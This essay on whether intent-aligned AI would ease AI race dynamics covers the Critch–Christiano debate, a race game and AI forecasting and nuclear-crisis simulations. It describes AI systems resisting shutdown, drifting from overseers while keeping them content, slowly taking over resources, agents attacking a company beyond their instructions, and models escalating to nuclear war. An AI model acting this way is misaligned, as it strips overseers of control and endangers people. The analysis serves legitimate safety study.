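# Whether intent-aligned AI would help humans solve the coordination failures behind multipolar catastrophe

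## What is a coordination failure, and what would an intent-aligned AI change?

A coordination failure is an outcome that everyone involved likes less than another they could have reached by acting together. Overfishing is the textbook case. A crew that holds back leaves its fish to the others, so even crews that are neither foolish nor malicious keep fishing until the fish run out.

*The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025), a paper on coordination failures in labour markets and AI governance, describes the development of advanced AI as a coordination failure. It argues that if all developers slowed down together, they would lower the risk of disaster and still get the benefits, yet development keeps accelerating. According to the paper, finishing first would not protect the winner, because a loss of control over advanced AI would hurt every actor, whoever built the system.

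Much technical work on AI safety has the narrower aim of building systems that try to do what their users want. Researchers disagree about how much success at this would help with the race itself. If every company and government had capable and loyal assistants, the assistants might help their users recognize a shared danger and reach an agreement, but the users might also use them to race more effectively.

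### What the terms mean

In *Clarifying “AI Alignment”*, Christiano (2018) calls an AI system aligned with its operator H when it "is trying to do what H wants it to do". He called this by the more specific name *intent alignment* in a 2021 interview with Daniel Filan on the AXRP podcast. The operator is the system's *principal*, the person or organisation on whose behalf it acts.

The definition concerns only motives. In Christiano's example, an assistant that buys apples for someone who prefers oranges is still aligned, because it was trying to get that person what they wanted. More knowledge would make the assistant better at its job without making it more aligned. An aligned assistant can also misread an instruction, miss a harmful side effect, or even build an unaligned AI while trying to build an aligned one. That last error matters a good deal if hurried developers use today's systems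 to build the next ones.

The definition also doesn't require a good principal, so an AI can be perfectly aligned with a tyrant who misuses it. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, count such misuse among the catastrophic risks of artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which they mean AI agents at least as proficient as the most competent humans in every cognitive domain.

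Christiano calls the definition extremely imprecise, and "what H wants" is the harder part of it. A company, for example, may want both to win a race and to survive it. He expects an aligned system to try to clarify its principal's preferences, asking when the question seems worth the interruption. Such an assistant would presumably warn a racing developer of a danger it noticed, if it believed the developer would want to know. It is less clear what the assistant would do if the developer heard the warning and decided to continue, though the natural reading looks like it would obey.

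An AI system is *corrigible* when it lets its principal correct it, redirect it or shut it down. An aligned system is usually corrigible, because it tries to do what its principal wants, including stopping when the principal wants it to. But an assistant that misjudges its principal may resist a shutdown because it believes the principal would regret it. A principal may also prefer a system that does not pause for approval, because pausing takes time.

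A *multipolar catastrophe* is a disaster on the scale of human extinction or permanent loss of control that arises from the interaction of several powerful actors, with no single one in charge. In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, Critch (2021) explains that people who study the future of AI call a world with several AI-enabled superpowers "multipolar" and a world with only one "unipolar". He tells stories in which humanity dies out and no single person or machine is the cause. A year earlier, in the podcast episode *Andrew Critch on AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety*, he had said that existential risk was most likely to come from competition among many AI systems and their stakeholders, through externalities, which are harms that fall on people other than those who decide. He and Christiano disagree about whether such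 a catastrophe could happen if every system were aligned.

Finally, actors may face an *alignment tax*, which is the speed, money or capability they give up by using an aligned system instead of an unaligned one. Jan Leike's *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* divides it into lost performance, the effort and expense of alignment work, and the time needed to make a newly trained model aligned enough to deploy. He writes that companies in a highly competitive market cannot bear much of this tax. Kokotajlo's *Three kinds of competitiveness* (2020) similarly distinguishes competition on performance, cost and date, with the worry that unaligned systems will outcompete aligned ones. Even where every system is aligned, precautions still slow actors down, since testing takes weeks and human review adds further delay.

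### The race game

An invented example makes the structure exact. Its numbers are round figures for easy arithmetic and estimate nothing.

Two developers compete for a prize worth 10, and each chooses to be careful or fast. If they move at equal speed, they get 5 each. If only one goes fast, it takes *g* = 3 from the other's share, so the split becomes 8 and 2. Each fast developer also adds a probability *q* of a catastrophe in which both lose *L* = 20. The game simply adds the two risks together, which is close enough when they are small. Even if the AI is obedient, the catastrophe could come from an aligned assistant's honest mistake, or from a war that one side starts for fear of losing.

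Let *q* be 10%. Each fast developer then lowers both players' expected payoffs by 0.1 × 20 = 2. The table gives the payoffs, with the first developer's number first.

| | Second developer careful | Second developer fast |
|---|---|---|
| **First developer careful** | 5, 5 | 0, 6 |
| **First developer fast** | 6, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the rival is careful, staying careful yields 5 and going fast yields 5 + *g* − *qL*, which is 6. If the rival is fast, staying careful yields 5 − *g* − *qL*, which is 0, and going fast yields 5 − 2*qL*, which is 1. Either way, going fast yields *g* − *qL* more than staying careful, so it is the better choice exactly when *qL* is less than *g*.

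With these numbers, the threshold is *q* = 15%. Above it, each developer prefers to be careful out of self-interest. Below it, both go fast, and at *q* = 10% they each get 1 instead of the 5 they could have had. Going fast lowers their combined payoff at any *q* above zero, because the extra 3 is only a transfer from the other developer, while the added catastrophe risk reduces the combined payoff by 2*qL*. The fast developer bears only half of that loss and doesn't count what the other loses, so below 15% each still gains by going fast.

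People tend to put the same reasoning less formally. In the Filan interview, Christiano imagines a society that is vaguely worried about AI but has no clear remedy to rally around. He expects everyone to say that if they hold back, "someone else will do it even worse than us". In the race game, that answer is correct for both rivals.

An assistant's loyalty alone does not change any number in the table. Better safety technology does lower *q*, but this can leave both developers worse off. At *q* = 20%, both are careful, they get 5 each, and the chance of catastrophe is zero. At *q* = 10%, going fast is safe enough to be worth choosing, so both do it, get 1 each, and face a 20% chance of catastrophe. This result depends on the game's simple design, in which careful developers add no risk and each side has only two options, but it shows why solving part of the safety problem does not necessarily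 reduce racing.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum build a similar table and reach a more hopeful conclusion. They begin with the view they oppose, on which each side gets 3 if neither races and 2 if both do, while a lone racer gets 4 and leaves the other with 0. Racing is then the better choice whatever the rival does. They first cut the payoff of a mutual race from 2 to 1 to reflect catastrophic risk, but racing is still the better choice. Then they cut the lone racer's payoff from 4 to 3, so that racing alone is no better than mutual restraint. They argue that a lead may not bring a "decisive strategic advantage", meaning enough superiority to take control over everyone else, because rivals can steal models or sabotage data centres, and a small lead may not be enough for domination.

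They warn that only the order of their payoffs matters, and that order determines whether reassurance helps. In their final table, a developer gains nothing by racing if it expects the rival to hold back, but still does better to race if it expects the rival to race (1 against 0), so reassurance is valuable. In the race game at 10%, reassurance is worthless because a developer certain that the rival will be careful still earns 6 by going fast. The difference depends on how much a developer gains by winning alone. Unlike the final table, *The Tragedy of Productivity* leans toward a large prize, describing a race in which the first to reach advanced AI might control entire markets. Neither work measures the size of that prize.

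### Three ways to change the outcome

The rule *qL* < *g* shows where help could enter.

Developers act on their estimate of *q*, so a better estimate can change their choice. If both think it is 10% and it is really 20%, an accurate and credible estimate moves both from fast to careful. But an accurate estimate won't always lead to caution. If the true figure is 5%, it reinforces each developer's choice to go fast, and they end with 3 each, still short of 5.

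An agreement with penalties works even if *q* doesn't change. Suppose both developers accept a fine *p* for going fast. Doing so is then worthwhile only if *g* is larger than *qL* + *p*. At *q* = 10%, a fine above 1 is enough if it is certain to be imposed. If inspectors catch only half the violations, the fine has to exceed 2. The agreement needs verification, meaning checks that each party is complying, and someone who will collect the fine.

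Finally, *g*, the lone fast developer's gain, could shrink. At *q* = 10%, the race stops once *g* falls below 2. Faster safety work would lower *g* somewhat because careful developers would lose less time, and a deal to share the prize would also help. But AI could also raise *g*. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe the argument, common among advocates of racing, that AI systems that speed up AI research could turn a modest lead into a very large one.

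### Why rational parties miss a bargain they both prefer

Both sides in the race game can see that a deal to be careful would give each of them 4 more than racing does. Political science has a well-developed account of why such deals fail. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, argues that because war destroys something, there should be a settlement that both sides prefer to fighting. A good explanation of war therefore has to show what keeps rational leaders from reaching that settlement. He finds three possible reasons.

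- **Private information.** Each side knows things about its own strength and resolve that the other does not, and each can gain by misrepresenting them. Talk alone may therefore fail to reveal which bargains are acceptable.
- **Inability to commit.** Both sides may prefer a bargain and still not reach it, because one of them would later have an incentive to break it and no authority exists to stop that.
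- **Indivisible stakes.** Some things, such as a throne, may not allow a split that both sides prefer to fighting.

Fearon thinks the third reason, indivisible stakes, is the weakest, because states can usually add side payments, link the dispute to other issues or take turns. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, goes further and argues that indivisible stakes are really commitment problems.

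The Russo-Japanese War of 1904 shows how hard it can be to share private information convincingly. Russian leaders were confident of beating Japan and refused to make real concessions. The Japanese chief of staff, whose side had far better intelligence, put Japan's odds of winning at fifty-fifty if it attacked at once. On Fearon's reading, Japan could not correct Russia's mistake because mere announcements would not have persuaded the Russians, and explaining the war plan could have ruined it. AI developers may face a similar problem if the only convincing proof of how advanced or how safe a system is would also reveal how it works.

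The race game has no private information, since both players know every number. They fail to cooperate because neither can commit to holding back. Fearon compares this problem to two gunslingers, each of whom would most like to shoot the other in the back but prefers mutual peace to a gunfight. Without a sheriff, neither can credibly promise to leave the other alone. Repeated dealings often sustain cooperation because each side can punish cheating later, but they don't help here, because the one who trusts wrongly may be dead. In Fearon's formal model, peace is not self-enforcing when the advantage of striking first is larger than the two sides' combined costs of war. The race game has a similar rule, in which *g* is the advantage of moving first and *qL* is the cost that deters a player from doing so. If the winner of an AI race could shut the loser out for good, the developers would be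 close to the gunslingers' position.

### The optimistic claim and the pessimistic claim

Optimists claim that intent-aligned assistants would weaken these obstacles by giving their principals sound estimates of a shared danger, finding terms that rivals can accept, making agreements easier to check and raising the penalty for breaking them. On this view, people would choose the better outcome if they could see it and trust each other to keep to it, so solving alignment would do much to end the race.

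The pessimistic claim is that competitive pressure would lead the same principals to hand power to the fastest systems, even those that are less careful and less corrigible, and that their assistants would help them do it. People could then lose control even though each system had done what its user asked. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum list this outcome as "gradual aligned AGI takeover".

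## Could every AI system serve its user and the result still be a catastrophe?

The pessimistic claim largely took its present form in two online discussions between Critch and Christiano. In November 2020, Critch published *Some AI Research Areas and Their Relevance to Existential Safety*, in which he rated fields of AI research by how much they would help humanity survive. He rated alignment research as generally unhelpful. He thought one of its few uses would be to build powerful systems that make the world safer, and he worried that this came close to taking over the world in the name of safety. Christiano replied in the comments that using aligned AI to make the world safer need not resemble a takeover, because it could also help people negotiate or draft agreements.

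Critch doubted that AI systems loyal to their users would be enough to keep society safe. In the same discussion, he wrote that giving everyone such a system means "turning up the volume" on each person's power to act. He argued that this does not automatically make a society better at surviving and may speed it toward a destructive outcome. He wanted AI systems to fit into society as well as serve their users, so that outsiders could see what a system does and whether it treats them fairly. When Christiano asked which risks he had in mind, Critch pointed him to a set of stories, which he published on 31 March 2021 as *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*.

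### The Production Web

The main story begins with an algorithm that combines language processing with planning. Competing firms use it to build "management assistants" that read a company's accounts and messages and recommend more profitable decisions. Managers soon find that the software can run their staff directly. Companies that automate less fall behind, so the software spreads through nearly every industry and sometimes replaces the chief executive.

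Highly automated companies close deals faster, and those in materials, construction, property and utilities begin to trade with one another. Together with robotic manufacturers, they form a network called the Production Web, which can build almost anything without outside input. One member develops an engineering assistant that upgrades the management software, and within a few years software and robots have replaced the human workers at most of these companies. The workers leave with generous retirement packages.

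People get cheap and plentiful goods, so few object. The companies switch to digital currencies because banks are too slow, and regulators lose the paper trail they relied on for audits. Board members can no longer tell whether the companies serve people or merely keep them content. Legal cases are also hard to bring, because antitrust law focuses on harm to consumers and the consumers are doing well. By the time people agree that the companies are pursuing something incompatible with human survival, the factories are well defended and everyone depends on them. The companies then use up things that people need and machines do not, such as farmland, drinking water and oxygen.

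Critch retells the story with the parts rearranged, but the ending stays the same. In one version, engineers automate their work before managers do. In another, the banks automate too, and governments demand detailed reports, but countries with looser rules boom until the stricter ones relax theirs or lose influence. He calls this kind of pattern a *robust agent-agnostic process*. It is robust because it recovers when something disturbs one of its parts, and agent-agnostic because it makes little difference who carries out which step.

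His example is a group walking to a restaurant. If one person gets distracted, the others keep going and that person catches up. Different people may lead at different times. It can be easier to talk the whole group out of going than to keep one person away.

In the Production Web, competitive pressure keeps the process on course by rewarding whoever produces faster. Critch therefore expects that aligning or shutting down individual companies would not be enough, since others would take over their steps. He recommends giving the agents strong preferences against human extinction and easing the competitive pressure through more cooperative ways of doing business. But the restaurant example doesn't cover what happens if every walker changes at once. If all the management software is aligned, any system that replaces one company's is aligned too.

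### Where would an aligned company go wrong?

Vanessa Kosoy, an alignment researcher, objected that the management assistants in the story fail to serve their users, so the story describes ordinary misalignment. Critch asked whether she was inferring this from the bad ending or could point to a particular decision that a system loyal to its user would not have made. He offered to explain how a loyal system could have made it.

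Christiano agreed that an aligned company would automate fully, join the trading network and produce about as efficiently as it could. But it would do so to benefit its shareholders, and he asked at which decision it would start using its resources against them. Someone who values production only for what it buys might delegate to a system that values production for its own sake, but that would be an alignment failure. He also asked why an aligned chief executive would not tell the board where things were heading. If food or oxygen ran short, he argued, machines working for people should try as hard to secure them as they do to build factories.

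Another commenter doubted that companies serve their shareholders even now. A company can raise its share price while poisoning the place where its shareholders live. An AI system that served the share price would do the same, so the outcome depends a good deal on whom or what the system serves.

Critch replied to Christiano with the example of a company run by an automated chief executive. At first the system meets regularly with the board, which corrects it. The meetings slow the company down, so the directors tell the system to consult them less often. It may warn that its decisions will match their wishes less closely, but they tell it to go ahead. Every board wishes the others would stop giving up oversight like this, but the boards never reach a deal, and Critch mentions antitrust law as one obstacle. By the time resources run short, each board has approved a long series of small losses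 of control. The companies have managed to bargain over simple goals, such as producing more, but not over complicated ones, such as protecting human values.

These boards are playing the race game, where "careful" means holding regular meetings and "fast" means holding none. This explains why the routine meetings stop better than it explains why the directors hear nothing afterwards. A company may be unable to compete if its board must approve every contract, but an urgent message that the whole economy is heading for disaster takes almost no effort to send. A system that still wanted what the directors want would presumably send it. The story therefore requires either that the system does not see the disaster coming, or that the directors read the message and decide they cannot stop unless their competitors do too.

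### Is the automated chief executive aligned?

Critch was unsure whether to call the chief executive in his scenario aligned or misaligned, because he treats alignment as a matter of degree. He expects research to improve alignment but never perfect it, and he thinks it very unsafe to treat a number close to 1 as if it were 1. For example, 0.9999 to the millionth power is about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴, not 1.

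Suppose 0.9999 is the chance that a single decision goes as the principal wanted. Then the tiny number is the chance that a million independent decisions all do, and the chance of a perfect record falls below one half after about 7,000 decisions. But a perfect record is necessary only if a single error is fatal and nobody repairs anything along the way. A million decisions would contain about 100 errors. If the board met after every thousand decisions, it would find no error about 90% of the time and would rarely find more than one. The arithmetic therefore supports Critch mainly where errors are irreversible or where the board has cancelled its meetings, as in his story.

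*AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) gives two further reasons why near-perfect alignment may not be enough. A faulty system that can copy itself may spread its fault to many others, and competition may favour systems whose behaviour has drifted in a profitable direction. Both would make errors harder to repair and less independent than in the simple calculation.

Christiano was willing to treat alignment as a matter of degree, but he thought Critch had described systems with very little of it. To him, a system that keeps its principal happy with each decision while drifting away from what the principal actually wants is "a paradigm example of being misaligned". So is a system that takes someone's property and won't return it on request unless the owner slows it down with daily checks. He argued that developers who had made no progress on alignment would end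 up with a system like that.

Großmann's paper also warns that people can describe almost any harmful result as unintended after the fact, so a charge of misalignment means little unless someone specifies the intention in advance. Critch had pressed Kosoy on much the same point. Christiano's criterion seems to meet this requirement, because a developer can test beforehand whether a system returns resources when asked and whether it behaves differently when nobody is checking.

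Whether the chief executive in Critch's account is intent-aligned depends on details that Critch left open. It is misaligned if it knows that the directors would hate the outcome and keeps them content in the meantime, but it is aligned and mistaken if it warned them, they ordered it to proceed anyway, and it now guesses wrong about their wishes because it can no longer ask. Critch's description of the early steps fits the second case well.

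The ending is harder to reconcile with AI that serves its users, because people try to stop the companies and cannot. A system that was trying to do what its owners wanted would stop when they told it to. A version with obedient companies would have to resemble overfishing. Each company would use up a little of the shared water and air because its owners would gain more from the extra production than they would lose from their own share of the damage. The owners would also have to keep ordering that production even as the air ran out.

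Changing the label does not make the boards safer or change their reasons for cancelling meetings. But better alignment would make their race less dangerous. If it cut *q* in the race game from 10% to 1%, both boards would still cancel their meetings, but each would get 4.6 instead of 1, and the chance of catastrophe would be 2% instead of 20%. At *q* = 0, racing would leave them no worse off. Christiano in effect believes that good alignment brings *q* close to zero in this story, while Critch expects a substantial risk to remain.

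Whether the automated chief executive counts as misaligned affects what researchers should do. If it does, the remedy is better alignment research. Christiano argued that boards in the story give up alignment to gain something else, so reducing what they must give up for alignment would lead them to keep more of it. Critch conceded that this would make the trade less tempting. But he thought companies already had strong reasons to make their systems do what they want, and that an additional researcher would achieve more by working on how companies and countries bargain.

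Another commenter suggested that the two men were imagining different meetings. If a small team can correct the system in a couple of days, the system is only slightly misaligned, and the problem is that competition makes even a two-day delay unacceptable. If correcting it takes a large share of the effort used to train it, Christiano's description fits better. Neither man settled how much work the correction would take.

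### What both sides accepted

A week after Critch's post, Christiano published his own failure story, *Another (outer) alignment failure story*. He called the two stories similar in many ways, and described his as part of an effort to work out what would happen if alignment turned out to be hard. Rohin Shah, who wrote a newsletter on alignment research, observed that Critch presented the disaster mainly as a failure of coordination and Christiano mainly as a failure of intent alignment, but that each story needed both failures. Shah argued that neither story would seem very plausible if people eliminated either failure or made it much less severe, and Critch agreed.

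Christiano had already said something close to this. He thought that aligning each system well with its user would basically resolve the problems in Critch's stories. He also thought humanity would handle extinction threats better if people could reach mutually beneficial deals more often, and he accepted that an aligned system doesn't automatically bargain successfully.

Shah's point is a judgement of plausibility, but if removing the alignment failure makes the Production Web implausible, then it is a poor example of a catastrophe in which every system serves its user. Critch could accept this without contradiction because he did not expect perfect alignment. He described the web as a whole as misaligned with human culture, while each part is aligned well enough with the people around it that they let it keep operating. He put the chance of extinction this century through such a race between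 two or more cultures at 10% or more, compared with about 3% at most for a single power taking over the world. He gave no calculation for either figure.

### Obedient systems and disastrous orders

Two other stories from the exchange more closely fit the assumption that every system is aligned. In the first, Critch's "Flash War", two countries each build AI to watch the other's weapons and set it to annihilate the enemy if it perceives an attack. One system malfunctions and starts a war that kills everyone. Putting people in charge of the final decision doesn't help if their orders are to retaliate whenever the system reports an attack.

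A commenter extended this to systems that advise leaders on strategy. The systems sincerely believe that a hair-trigger threat is the safest policy, and they persuade their leaders to adopt it. The threats then set off a war that moves too fast for anyone to intervene. Everyone was trying to do the right thing for their own side, but the systems were worse at strategy than their leaders believed. Because an aligned system can be mistaken, these systems still count as aligned, so a catastrophe with only aligned systems is at least possible. The story requires leaders to hand over an irreversible decision to systems that are bad at predicting the consequences, which Carl Shulman, another participant, thought unlikely.

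In the second story, two cultures both want to preserve human values, but a group that cares more about efficient business grows up within one of them. The group makes its culture richer and more threatening, so the rival culture lets a similar group grow to keep up. The people who come to power no longer care whether humanity survives, and Critch specifies that their technology is aligned with them. This fits the definition of intent alignment, as would an AI loyal to a tyrant.

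Christiano asked why people who want only power would outgrow people who care about human flourishing and also invest for the future, and he and Critch disagreed about how large the advantage would be. Critch suggested that the production-minded parts of rival societies would cooperate with each other better than the societies themselves do, and so overwhelm them. Christiano replied that an American widget maker that freely shared its methods with Chinese firms would lose ground to an American competitor that sold them, so he saw no reason for competition to favour the firm that shared. Critch answered that highly automated companies could still agree on lower prices for each other when both would gain. But companies that bargain so well might also manage a deal to keep their board meetings. Critch doubted this because he thought production was simpler to bargain over than human values, which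 is plausible, though he gave no example of this difference.

### Does alignment compose?

Papers from 2026 state the pessimistic claim more generally. Großmann writes that alignment does not *compose*, meaning that a group of aligned systems need not be aligned as a group. He argues that developers can use a model's alignment to justify deploying it only if the model stays aligned when it interacts with other aligned systems. If researchers need a separate concept of collective alignment, the original guarantee has already failed to extend to the group. The same problem arises when the group interacts with human institutions.

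This is logically right, as the race game showed. Christiano had granted it when he said that aligned systems are not automatically good at bargaining. But he disputed that the damage could reach the scale of extinction while the systems were able to see it coming and tell their principals. The absence of a guarantee doesn't show that disaster is likely.

Großmann also cites experiments from *AI Organizations are More Effective but Less Aligned than Individual Agents* (2026), which compared single AI agents with organisations of several agents on consultancy and software tasks. According to Großmann, the models had been trained to follow the written principles that Anthropic, an AI company, sets for its model Claude. On average, the organisations did better on business goals but worse on ethics. Single agents refused more often, but this explains only part of the difference, because the work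 they did produce was also less harmful. Human raters also judged the organisations' proposals less ethical. In an organisation, one agent wrote a first proposal and others with different specialities revised it, which made it better for business but often less ethical.

This is useful evidence about what may happen inside a company. It is weaker evidence about races between companies, because the agents in an organisation worked together on one task and had no rival principals to bargain with. The ethics score is also different from intent alignment. If a user cared only about profit, the organisation might have served them better than the single agent did. Großmann notes that the studies he cites define alignment in different ways, and that none shows that the individual agents were perfectly aligned beforehand.

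His example from the summer of 2026, in which OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face, has a similar limit. One agent noted that the attack was outside the intended scope but continued because the task was impossible and its "peers" were "doing it". The group may have made matters worse, but the agent had recognized that it was acting against its instructions.

*Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical case in which three competing reservation systems in San Francisco make phantom bookings to secure tables for their users. The restaurants' systems respond by overbooking. On a Friday evening, fully booked restaurants have empty tables and hundreds of people cannot get dinner, although every system has performed flawlessly on its own objective. This is a familiar kind of coordination failure, and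 a mild one, because diners can complain afterwards and restaurants can start charging deposits.

Trivedi and colleagues go further and explain why a very capable system might not foresee such results. A system learns from the world as it was before the system was deployed. Once it is in use, people and other systems adapt to it, and the harder it exploits an old pattern, the sooner they change their behaviour and the pattern disappears. Predicting their responses does not fully solve the problem, because they may also respond to the prediction, and the number of possible combinations of responses soon becomes too large to model.

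This adds something to the 2021 exchange, because it gives a reason why Christiano's aligned chief executive might fail to warn its board. How much it adds depends on what the warning has to contain. The chief executive could probably warn that water or oxygen was running out without forecasting exactly how thousands of automated companies would respond to one another, which may well be impossible. A fishing crew can likewise know that the fish are running out without predicting where every other boat will go. Even after such a warning, the board would still need the other boards to act on theirs.

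## Would honest AI advice be enough to stop a race?

Governments can do more with a warning than company boards can. In the discussion under Critch's 2021 post, Carl Shulman used this point to argue that reasonably good alignment would remove most of the risk Critch described.

Shulman starts from the modest assumption that alignment works well enough for a leader's own AI not to lie about a coming extermination. Very capable AI advisers would then tell the governments of the major powers where a war or unregulated AI was likely to lead. They would say explicitly that the top leaders would die along with everyone else.

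These governments could also act on what they learned. Shulman put the yearly output of the United States, its NATO allies and Japan at more than $40 trillion and China's at more than $14 trillion, and said AI and computing were even more concentrated. They already regulate companies and invade small countries for much less serious reasons. A handful of them could force a slowdown, since they are few enough to bargain with one another and rich enough to bear a large cost and still stay ahead of everyone else. Within each country, the advisers would help officials spot and stop any company or company's software that tried to overthrow the government.

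The last step concerns motive. Shulman thought that preventing an AI catastrophe would be more like avoiding nuclear war than cutting carbon emissions. Leaders who avoid a nuclear war save their own lives, whereas a country that cuts its emissions pays immediately and most of the benefit goes to other countries and later generations.

Shulman accepted that the argument weakens if AI lets small firms or countries match the superpowers before anyone can block them. It also weakens if leaders already understand a risk and accept it, because an adviser can't do much about that. When Critch asked how sure he was that America and China would not race to give up control of their AI, Shulman conceded that they "might well wreck the world by knowingly taking gargantuan risks" even with aligned advisers, although he thought they probably wouldn't.

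### What a warning changes in the race game

Suppose both leaders in the race game believe that *q* is 10%, so both go fast. Their advisers then convince them that it is really 20%. The payoffs become:

| | Second leader careful | Second leader fast |
|---|---|---|
| **First leader careful** | 5, 5 | −2, 4 |
| **First leader fast** | 4, −2 | −3, −3 |

Being careful is now the better choice whatever the rival does, since 5 is higher than 4 and −2 is higher than −3. Both leaders slow down and avoid a 40% chance of catastrophe without a treaty, inspectors or trust in each other.

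Advice can also change how bad people expect the catastrophe to be. Someone who expected a national setback but learns that the catastrophe would kill them and their family might triple *L* from 20 to 60. The highest risk at which they would still go fast then falls from 15% to 5%, so a 10% risk is enough to stop the race.

Both leaders need an adviser. If only one learns that *q* is 20%, that leader slows down and gets −2, while the other keeps racing and gets 4. The informed leader would like to warn the rival, but the rival has good reason to doubt the warning, because every leader gains from a careful rival whatever the true risk is. This is Fearon's problem of private information. Shulman's proposal avoids it because neither leader has to take the other's word. But the proposal works only if both systems are good enough to find the right answer and both leaders believe them.

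Now suppose *q* really is 10%. An honest adviser has to tell each leader that going fast is in their interest, so both race as before. The adviser can add that both would do better under a deal, but they already knew that. Honest advice therefore ends races that rest on a mistake, but not those in which each leader really is better off going fast. *Using AI to enhance societal decision making*, a guide from the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, similarly distinguishes failures in which people misread the facts from failures in which they know of a problem but don't act or coordinate.

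Good news can even start a race, just as better safety technology did when it cut *q* from 20% to 10%. In this game, honest advice helps leaders who would otherwise have raced, but it can hurt those who would have been careful. Suppose *q* is equally likely to be 4% or 24%, and nobody knows which. The average is 14%, so both leaders race, for an expected payoff of −0.6 each. If their advisers can tell them the true value, they race only at 4%, and the expected payoff rises to 4.2. But if the two possibilities are 6% and 26%, the average is 16%, so leaders who don't know the true value are careful and get 5. Knowing it would lower their expected payoff to 3.8, because they would race if *q* were 6%.

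Critch raised a related worry about beliefs that make themselves true, though only as a hedge. A leader who expects a rival to cheat may cheat first. This can't happen in the race game at 10%, where going fast is better whatever the rival does. It can happen in Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's final table, where racing and holding back are worth exactly the same to a leader whose rival holds back. An honest adviser would rarely put the chance of the rival racing at zero. If it says 5%, holding back is worth 2.85 and racing 2.90, so an accurate doubt leads both leaders to race. An extra 0.1 for mutual restraint would break the tie and reverse this result.

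### Leaders who trust the wrong adviser

Shulman's comparison with nuclear weapons is reassuring because the nuclear powers have so far avoided destroying each other. Critch's "Flash War", in which a false alarm sets off massive retaliation, arises from the same practice of deterrence. In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, he accepted that more reliable detectors would make such a war less likely. But he thought the habit of answering threats with threats was just as much a cause, along with deep distrust and the lack of any way to de-escalate. He also said a slow war would give peacemakers more chances to intervene.

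In the commenter's version, well-meaning advisers talk their leaders into hair-trigger threats. This challenges Shulman more directly, because the leaders get sincere advice and it is bad. Shulman answered that if AI were powerful enough for leaders to let it launch nuclear weapons on its own, he would expect it not to be awful at forecasting that danger. Bargaining might still end in mutual destruction, but that shouldn't be much of a surprise, because the adviser would have given calibrated odds beforehand.

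The commenter was less sure that leaders would know which systems to trust. They might see a system outperform people in many fields and wrongly assume that it does so in this one. Competition would leave them less time to test it, and governments have relied on overconfident military bureaucracies before. Once a war had begun, leaders might also be afraid to take back control because events were moving too fast. If they did judge their systems well, it might be because research on cooperation had supplied realistic simulations for testing them.

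Much of this disagreement is about whether an AI that is skilled at other tasks will also be skilled in a crisis. If so, a system that leaders have good reason to trust on other matters will also predict the war.

### What forecasting tournaments measure

AI forecasting improved quickly during 2026. In February, the forecasting platform Metaculus (2026) said that its professional forecasters still beat AI models and projected that the models would pass them by mid-2027. Metaculus later reported that 173 bots forecast on 297 scored questions in a tournament it was running at the time. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review of 11 analyses, found that the professional team had beaten the bot team in every comparison up to that point.

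By the summer, the gap between AI and human forecasters had largely closed. In July, the Forecasting Research Institute announced that AI agents had probably reached parity with skilled human forecasters on its ForecastBench test, according to Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026). On 5 September, an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time, and other AIs placed second and fifth among hundreds of entrants, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. *Tetlock Among the Machines*, whose writer works with an AI forecasting firm, still describes such cup results as more like exhibition matches than strict head-to-head contests.

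This supports Shulman's expectation that capable systems will forecast well. But tournament questions are mostly about whether something will happen within a few months, while a leader in a race needs to know what a choice would lead to, such as whether a rival would pull ahead if the country slowed down. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems on such conditional questions about a year earlier, and that the systems did significantly worse on them than on ordinary questions. The experts consulted for the article expected gradual improvement and thought the systems were still behind the best human forecasters.

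The other difficulty is the lack of precedent. Telling the Future attributes much of the AI systems' advantage to speed, which lets them base nearly every part of a forecast on past frequencies and detailed analysis. Nobody has past frequencies for losing control of advanced AI. Yet the result of the race game depends on whether *q* is above or below 15%, and an adviser whose estimate could be off by five points either way can't settle that question if the true value is between 10% and 20%.

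The forecasting systems were intent-aligned in a narrow sense, since their developers wanted accurate forecasts and the systems apparently tried to produce them. But no developer preferred a wrong answer to an unwelcome one, so the tournaments measured competence and left open whether a system would tell a president bad news the president did not want to hear.

### Language models in a nuclear crisis

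In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) tested behaviour in crises more directly by having three language models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, play the leaders of two invented nuclear powers. Every pair of models met six times and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. On each turn, both sides assessed the situation, predicted the other's next move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. The actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. The simulation occasionally replaced a nuclear-level action with a more extreme one, and only the side that had acted knew this was an accident.

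In 95% of the games at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, and 76% reached threats of a strategic nuclear strike. The models could choose from eight kinds of concession, but none did, even when losing badly. After a nuclear-level move, the opponent backed down only 25% of the time. A side reached all-out nuclear war three times. Gemini chose it once, and in the other two cases GPT-5.2 chose an extreme but lesser action that the accident rule then escalated to all-out war. Those two cases look much like the malfunction in the Flash War.

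The models were often good at predicting each other, but less so under time pressure. In one game, Claude was well ahead with one turn left. It noted that desperation might overcome GPT-5.2's reluctance to use nuclear weapons, but predicted only a demonstration. GPT-5.2 instead made a strategic nuclear threat and won. Payne repeatedly found that in games with a deadline, the models recognized signs of danger and still forecast restraint.

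Deadlines also changed how the models behaved. GPT-5.2 was cautious in games without a deadline and lost all of them to the other models. With a deadline, it won 75% of its games and used tactical nuclear weapons in every one. An AI race has something like a deadline, because a developer that expects its rival to finish first may see little point in waiting.

The rules explain part of the aggression. The side that escalated further gained territory, territory decided who won, and no game could end in a settlement. Payne did not run the same simulation with human players, although he cites earlier work in which language models were significantly more aggressive than national security experts in a simulated US–China crisis. He acknowledges that 21 games are too few for robust statistics on every finding.

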